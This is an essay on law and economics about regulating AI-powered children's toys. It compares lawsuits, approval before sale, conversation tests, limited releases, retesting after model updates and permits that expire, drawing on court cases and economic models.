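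American courts may hold model companies liable in a similar way. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. Sharkey expects more such claims, and cites the California Supreme Court's reasoning that a component maker may be the only company the injured person can realistically sue. She also cites a 2019 U.S. Supreme Court decision that turbine manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that their turbines needed but other companies made. By analogy, a company that knows its model is going into toys for toddlers could have a duty to add safeguards.

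The leading cases conflict on whether online marketplaces are strictly liable for what third parties sell through them. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that a third party had sold on its site. The next year the Texas Supreme Court refused to hold Amazon strictly liable after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. The family could not bring the seller, a Chinese merchant, to court, so the ruling left them with nobody to sue over the sale.

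### Do lawsuits bring out information?

Sharkey's main argument for liability is that it forces companies to produce information. If the threat of damages doesn't make a company look for harm, a lawsuit can compel it to hand over its documents, and regulators can use the information to write better rules. She quotes the Supreme Court's observation that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover hazards the agency has missed. She concludes that AI developers must do more than test a model before release and file the results.

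The Character.AI litigation gives this argument some support. In November 2025, while the case was still pending, the company ended open-ended chats for users under 18. Legislators and journalists had also put pressure on the company, so the suit was not the only cause, but it helped bring about the change sooner than a verdict would have.

The same case illustrates the main objections to liability. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and the settlement, longer than many AI toys have been on sale. By contrast, PIRG got FoloToy to act within days of publishing its tests.

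Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets. The case settled before a jury could see the evidence. TikTok and Snap also settled a youth addiction case on undisclosed terms shortly before trial, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Families have good reasons to settle, including needing the money and wanting to avoid a painful trial, so the solution probably has to come from the law. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and other legislatures could do the same for AI. The new EU directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but this does not cover cases that settle.

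Lawsuits work far better for a burn or a death than for a harm that develops slowly. Suppose a girl talks to an AI teddy bear every night from age three to age six and has trouble making friends at nine. She may have owned three AI toys and changed schools twice, and nobody can know how she would have fared without the toys. No lawyer is likely to take the case, so the company never has to disclose its records. Lawsuits will therefore produce the least information about the hazards that researchers understand least.

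Finally, the threat of damages does little to deter a company that has no money or can't be found. The EU's chain of liable companies helps, because if a bear comes from a maker outside Europe with no importer or representative, the family can sue a company that stored and dispatched the bear. If it comes from China only through the post, there is no such company to sue. Member states may set up compensation funds for people who can't recover from anyone, but they don't have to.

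### When approval blocks lawsuits

Sharkey's combination of strict review and lawsuits is modeled on drugs and medical devices, but US law now largely bars such lawsuits over the most strictly reviewed devices.

In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure in Charles Riegel's blocked artery, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued under New York law. The catheter had gone through the FDA's full approval process, and a 1976 statute forbids states to impose any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against the couple eight to one. It reasoned that full approval sets federal requirements for the particular device, because the maker must sell it as approved. A jury that found the design defective would in effect be imposing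 a different requirement, so the statute barred the claim.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, added that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the design has helped. This argument is serious for heart devices but weaker for a talking bear, whose benefits to other children are modest and uncertain.

Under the ruling, a patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements and state law forbids the same conduct. The Court had held in 1996 that clearance, the FDA's lighter route, usually does not protect a maker from suits, because it mostly compares a device with an older one. The drug statute has no comparable clause, and in 2009 the Court allowed a patient to sue over the warning on an approved drug. Toys are closer to drugs. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a federal safety rule does not relieve a company of liability under state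 law, so a laboratory certificate for a talking bear's seams and battery would not stop a suit over what the bear said.

Congress would have to choose one of these models if it created an approval system for AI toys. A broad shield would serve families poorly, because approval is least likely to catch rare failures and harms that develop slowly, and lawsuits would be one of the few remaining ways to discover them. Companies could reasonably object that an official had already examined the toy and that juries in fifty states should not each reopen the decision. A narrower shield would meet much of that objection. It could cover only the hazards that officials had tested, such as answers about knives and matches, and only the version of the chatbot they had seen.

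If a company released a new model outside its approved change plan, it would break the terms of approval, so families could probably still sue. If the new model fell within the plan, the company might keep its protection from lawsuits even though no official had tested that model. Legislators could prevent this by suspending the protection whenever the company changes the model, until an independent party has tested the new one.

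## Which regime fits which hazard

An approval system that blocks lawsuits gives up whatever the threat of being sued was doing to keep companies careful. For some companies that isn't much. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that bear on how far the law should rely on lawsuits and how far on safety rules:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or a public authority;
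- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- how likely its victims are to sue;
- what each regime costs to run.

Lawsuits work best when the company knows more about its product than the authority does, because the company can then choose the precautions that suit it. They work poorly when the company has little money or its victims rarely sue, since a company tends to ignore harm it doesn't expect to pay for. A safety rule still applies to the company in those cases. Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than safety rules, because courts have work only after someone is hurt, while an authority has to check the safe products too.

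### What the threat of damages is worth

Suppose a toymaker can buy a better filter for $60,000, which would cut the chance that its bears cause $10 million of harm from 2% to 1%. The filter prevents $100,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying.

If a filter lowers the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point, it prevents $100,000 of harm on average. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy the filter if it cost less than that. If the filter costs more than $50,000, two other kinds of company won't buy it. A company with $3 million in assets can't lose more than $3 million, so the filter saves it only $30,000. A much richer company whose victims sue half the time saves $50,000. A company with $3 million in assets whose victims sue half the time saves $15,000.

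In general, the saving is the drop in the chance of harm, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Courts could make up for lawsuits that are never filed by doubling the damages in the cases that do reach them. That would persuade the rich company, but not the one with $3 million, which already can't pay ordinary damages.

A law requiring the filter would reach all these companies, provided the authority knew the filter was worth its price. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers an authority that can't tell dangerous companies from safe ones. In the paper's example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the company. Each company knows its own figure, but the authority knows only the range, so it has to require every company to spend the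 same amount on safety, and the best amount is $86.12.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if companies can also be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | The safety rule | $86.12 |

Where lawsuits are a fairly strong threat, combining them with a safety rule is better than using either alone. The more dangerous companies spend more on safety than the rule requires because they fear being sued, so the regulator can relax the rule and spare the safer companies some needless expense. Where the threat is weak, lawsuits add nothing to the rule.

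Many sellers of AI toys are probably closer to the bottom of that table. Apitor couldn't pay a $500,000 penalty, and a family that never finds out what its toy said won't sue. Toymakers also make less use of their knowledge than the companies in Shavell's model do. FoloToy could have talked to its bear for an hour in 2025, but PIRG published what happened. Administrative costs still favor lawsuits, though only slightly if the pre-sale rule requires a short test.

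### When nobody knows what a court will want

Lawsuits can also lead to the wrong level of care when a company is rich enough to pay and every victim would sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company has to guess how much care the court will require. If it can guess quite accurately, it takes a little more care than necessary to reduce the risk of losing. If it has almost no idea, a bit more care hardly changes its chance of losing, so it takes too little.

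A minimum rule before sale makes companies take more care, which helps when they are very unsure and makes things worse when they are already overcautious. Where lawsuits remain possible, the rule should require less care than would be ideal, because the fear of being sued leads companies to take the additional care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed in a comment that this argument needs one mild extra assumption.

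In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. Talking toys are much more like genetic engineering was then, because no court has said how many conversations a careful toymaker should test or how many bad answers it may leave in. Most US design defect claims depend on a similar weighing of risks against benefits, so the reasoning probably applies to them too, even though they aren't strictly negligence claims.

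### The Collingridge dilemma

In these models, either the companies or the authority knows the size of the risk. With a new technology, perhaps nobody does. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended trial and error in small steps, with designs flexible enough that people can learn from mistakes before they become expensive.

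Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a similar problem. A regulator learns about an activity's side effects only after the activity has begun, when undoing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should promise at the start not to reconsider whether to allow the activity.

AI toys avoid part of the dilemma because a toymaker can change a filter on its servers as easily in the third year as in the first, so answers about knives remain easy to correct. The effects of attachment take longer to appear and become harder to reverse. Parents will find it hard to take away a bear that a child has slept beside for a year, and a company that earns its money from nightly conversations will fight a limit on their length.

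### Two arguments

Someone who wants control after sale could argue from four premises:

1. No test before sale can cover open-ended use.
2. Evidence about the hazards that tests miss comes from use.
3. A company can correct software after it has sold the toy.
4. Money can compensate for harm that happens before the correction.

So the law should let companies sell AI toys, and then monitor them, correct them and make companies pay for injuries.

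Someone who wants control before sale could argue from four others:

1. Some harm to children may be irreversible.
2. Testers can find gross failures cheaply.
3. Some sellers could not pay for the harm they cause.
4. Nobody will produce evidence of safety unless the law demands it.

So the law should keep an AI toy off the market until its maker has shown that it is acceptably safe.

### Does the case for control after sale hold up?

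Testing before sale is worth doing if it finds enough hazards, even though no test can cover open-ended use. Crash tests don't cover every crash, and nobody proposes to abolish them. Even a short test finds toys that readily hold sexual conversations or explain how to light a match. The limits of testing justify relying on control after sale only for rare failures and slow harms, which tests are likely to miss.

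A company can learn from how people use its product, but only if it records the conversations and reviews them. It doesn't need unlimited sales to do this, since a few hundred families can reveal many of the faults that 50,000 would.

The best reason to allow the sale of imperfect toys, at least for rare failures, is that a company can correct its software. But a correction can't take back what a child has already heard. Deleting the line in which a robot begs a child to stay, for example, won't undo an attachment the child has already formed. Correction also depends on the company looking for faults, repairing them more reliably than Alilo did, and staying in business.

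The claim about compensation is the weakest of the four. Damages can pay for treating a burn, but they don't remove the scar. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, an economics article, shows that relying only on negligence suits is inefficient when compensation is necessarily partial, as it is for death or serious injury, and that the best policy may add safety rules. Families would also often recover little for a child's distress or for harm that develops slowly. Compensation works reasonably well for minor injuries and damaged property, which are the least serious concerns about AI toys.

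### Does the case for control before sale hold up?

Bicycles and swimming pools can kill children, but they stay on sale under safety rules. The possibility of permanent harm matters more when nobody knows how likely it is and waiting has few downsides, which is roughly the case with AI toys. That possibility supports checks against dangerous instructions, which can lead directly to injury. It gives weaker support to a ban based on children's attachment to the toys, because researchers haven't yet established whether that attachment causes lasting harm.

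Gross failures are cheap to find for most of the market. Suppose a laboratory spends 200 hours talking to a bear, at $50 an hour. The $10,000 bill adds 20 cents to the cost of each bear for a company that sells 50,000. For a company that sells 500, it adds $20, which is a lot for a $99 toy, so small makers have some reason to complain. The claim doesn't extend to rare failures or slow harms.

Some sellers clearly can't pay damages, which justifies stricter rules for them than for Mattel. Compulsory insurance might be an alternative to stricter rules. In the filter example, an insurer covering the full $10 million would save $100,000 on average if the toymaker bought the filter, so it could cut the premium by more than the filter's price. The company with $3 million would then have the same reason to buy the filter as a rich one. But major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related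 liabilities from corporate policies (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). If no insurer would cover a product, requiring insurance would effectively ban it.

PIRG, NBC News and Common Sense Media have all produced evidence of gross failures, so the claim that nobody else will produce evidence is false for failures of that kind. The Cato Institute post proposes building on this work with voluntary standards, independent laboratories and ratings like those the Entertainment Software Rating Board gives video games. Such ratings could help parents choose, but a chatbot's rating, unlike a finished game's, may be out of date as soon as the company changes the model. Outside testers have also examined only a handful of toys each year, all of them already on sale.

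For rare failures and slow harms, the claim is close to true. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) explains why a company may choose not to look for harms. In its model, a company splits its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the likely harm is moderate, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows how harmful it is, so evidence can only bring the company a fine. If the likely harm is large, the regulator bans the product if there is no evidence, but the fine for a proven harm takes all the profit. In both cases, the company gains nothing by investigating.

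The model covers products that a company can't easily modify, such as asbestos, whereas an AI toy such as a talking bear is easy to modify. A toymaker that finds a fault can quietly repair it before anyone imposes a fine, so it has more reason to look for faults than the companies in the model, but no more reason to report them. The law for AI toys may therefore need to focus less on making companies look for faults and more on making them report what they find.

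Neither argument holds for every hazard, so the more promising designs combine checks before and after sale.

### A minimum conversation test

Before a toy went on sale, a laboratory would hold, say, 100 conversations of an hour each and 600 of ten minutes each, a total of 200 hours, as priced above. The testers would steer the conversations toward matches, weapons, pills, sex and self-harm, and the toy would fail if it gave even one dangerous answer.

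This test would very probably stop a toy like Kumma or the Contixo cat. But a clean result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 200 for the short conversations and one in 33 for the long ones. The test also would not detect slow harms or problems with next month's model, and a seller who forges paint certificates would forge this certificate too.

The maker would pay for the pre-sale test. Laboratories that already test toys could run it if they hired people who understand language models. A public body would write the questions and change them often. In the EU, notified bodies with the right expertise could also run the test. In the United States, Congress or a state would first have to give an agency the job.

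A test this modest is consistent with several of the economic models. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorization where people keep learning about a product after its release, and conclude that authorization should be lenient wherever regulators use it. They would block lawsuits over activities that greatly benefit outsiders, but allow them where those benefits are small, to discourage too much experimenting. A talking bear does little for anyone outside the household, so families should still be able to sue over a toy that has passed the test. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. If testing is cheap, adding liability to compulsory testing comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay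 damages in full.

### A limited release with reports

After a toy passes the test, the company could give it to 500 volunteer families and monitor its use before general sale. At 20 conversations per family each week, a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would happen about four times in four weeks. If the company had sold 50,000 toys at once, the same failure would have happened about 400 times in the same period.

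Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar design with a theoretical model. In it, a tax on expected harm doesn't work well because developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't see what they believe. Making developers pay for harm that actually occurs has the same weakness, since optimists don't expect to have to pay. The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to allow wider release or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but one that exaggerated the risk could still hold back good toys.

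In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have followed. US and German authorities run similar programs for self-driving vehicles.

For toys, a one-month limited release to 500 children would catch many rare failures and problems with speech recognition. But it would have only about a one in three chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and a month is too short to show effects on children's friendships. The maker would have to run the trial and delay the full release, and an authority would have to pay someone to read the reports. The 500 children would be exposed to the risk first, which is hard to defend unless the toy has already passed a test and a parent stays nearby.

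Some opponents of a ban might accept this. Hinduja writes approvingly of the Cambridge researchers' call for testing with children before release, enforceable standards, and labels showing what a toy records and the age it was tested for.

### Plans and retests for updates

The simplest way to deal with updates is to repeat the conversation test after every change of model. That would catch a new version that had become willing to talk about sex. Four changes a year would cost $40,000, or 80 cents a bear for the company with 50,000 customers and $80 a bear for the one with 500. Small makers would have to change models less often, which might be good.

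A change plan like the FDA's would be cheaper for updates the company can foresee, but it would not catch problems that its tests miss. Urgent repairs need an exception that lets the company fix the toy at once and test it within, say, ten days. Whoever originally tested the toy could check the plan, at the company's expense.

Both measures assume that the toymaker knows when the model has changed, but it may not know if another company runs the model. To detect changes, the toymaker could ask its own service the same 1,000 questions every night. If the number of bad answers rose from about one to about ten, an engineer would notice by morning. This test would miss rarer faults.

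It would be better still if the supplier had to give notice of changes to the model. Sharkey argues that courts should place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily prevent the harm. In one of her examples, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued in Florida, and the court let a product claim over the Lyft app proceed largely because Lyft was best placed to control the app's risks. By the same reasoning, the supplier should have to announce changes because only it knows about them in advance, and the toymaker should have to test the toy with the changed model because only it knows the toy.

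### Permits that expire

A permit to sell a toy could lapse after two years unless the company submitted its monitoring record. The record might include how many conversations the toy had held, how many went wrong, what the company repaired and which models it used. Officials would catch sellers who had stopped monitoring and have a regular occasion to apply new research on attachment, but if they relied on renewals alone, they would miss anything that went wrong in between. Renewal also wouldn't settle what should happen to toys children already have, because a lapsed permit could end only sales or also shut down the servers.

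In Figueroa and colleagues' model, companies investigate only if they would otherwise lose the market and could still make some profit after producing the evidence. Renewable permits could meet both conditions if missing evidence ended the permit and companies that honestly reported and repaired a fault faced little or no penalty. If a regulator fined companies heavily for every fault they reported, they would soon report few of them.

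Permits are the most demanding design for the government. If permits lasted two years and 300 AI toys were on sale, 150 would come up for renewal each year. Reviewing them would take one or two full-time officials at the 20 hours the FDA spends on an average clearance, or about 90 at the 1,200 hours it spends on a full approval. Fees could cover the lighter reviews. Companies would also invest less in a toy that they might have to withdraw in two years, which is one reason a regulator might promise not to reopen some decisions. That promise makes more sense for a toy's physical construction, such as a bear's seams, than for its conversation.

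### Hazards against regimes

The table shows how well each regime would deal with each hazard if the law used it alone and the seller obeyed the law.

| Hazard | Test or approval before sale | Temporary ban on AI toys | Conduct rules | Monitoring, updates and recalls | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, small parts, hot batteries | Good, with repeatable tests | Poor, since silent toys have them too | Poor | Fair, because many owners miss recalls | Good, if the seller can pay |
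| Dangerous answers that come up often | Good, and cheap | Good, but bans safe toys too | Fair, if a rule forbids such answers | Fair, because some children hear them first | Fair for burns, poor for distress |
| Dangerous answers that come up rarely | Poor, unless the test is very large | Good, but bans safe toys too | Poor, because one bad answer may be chance | Good, if the company looks | Fair, with expert evidence |
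| New faults after an update | Fair, with retests or a change plan | Poor for toys already sold | Poor | Good, with staged releases | Fair |
| Misuse or leaks of children's data | Fair, since a tester can check security | Poor for toys already sold | Good | Fair, because leaks surface late | Poor in the US, fair in the EU |
| A toy that pleads with a child to stay | Good, and takes minutes | Good, but bans other toys too | Good, since the feature is easy to prove | Good, since an update can remove it | Poor |
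| Slow harm to friendships or development | Poor, because no test exists | Unknown, because nobody has measured the harm | Fair, by limiting features | Poor, without long studies | Poor |
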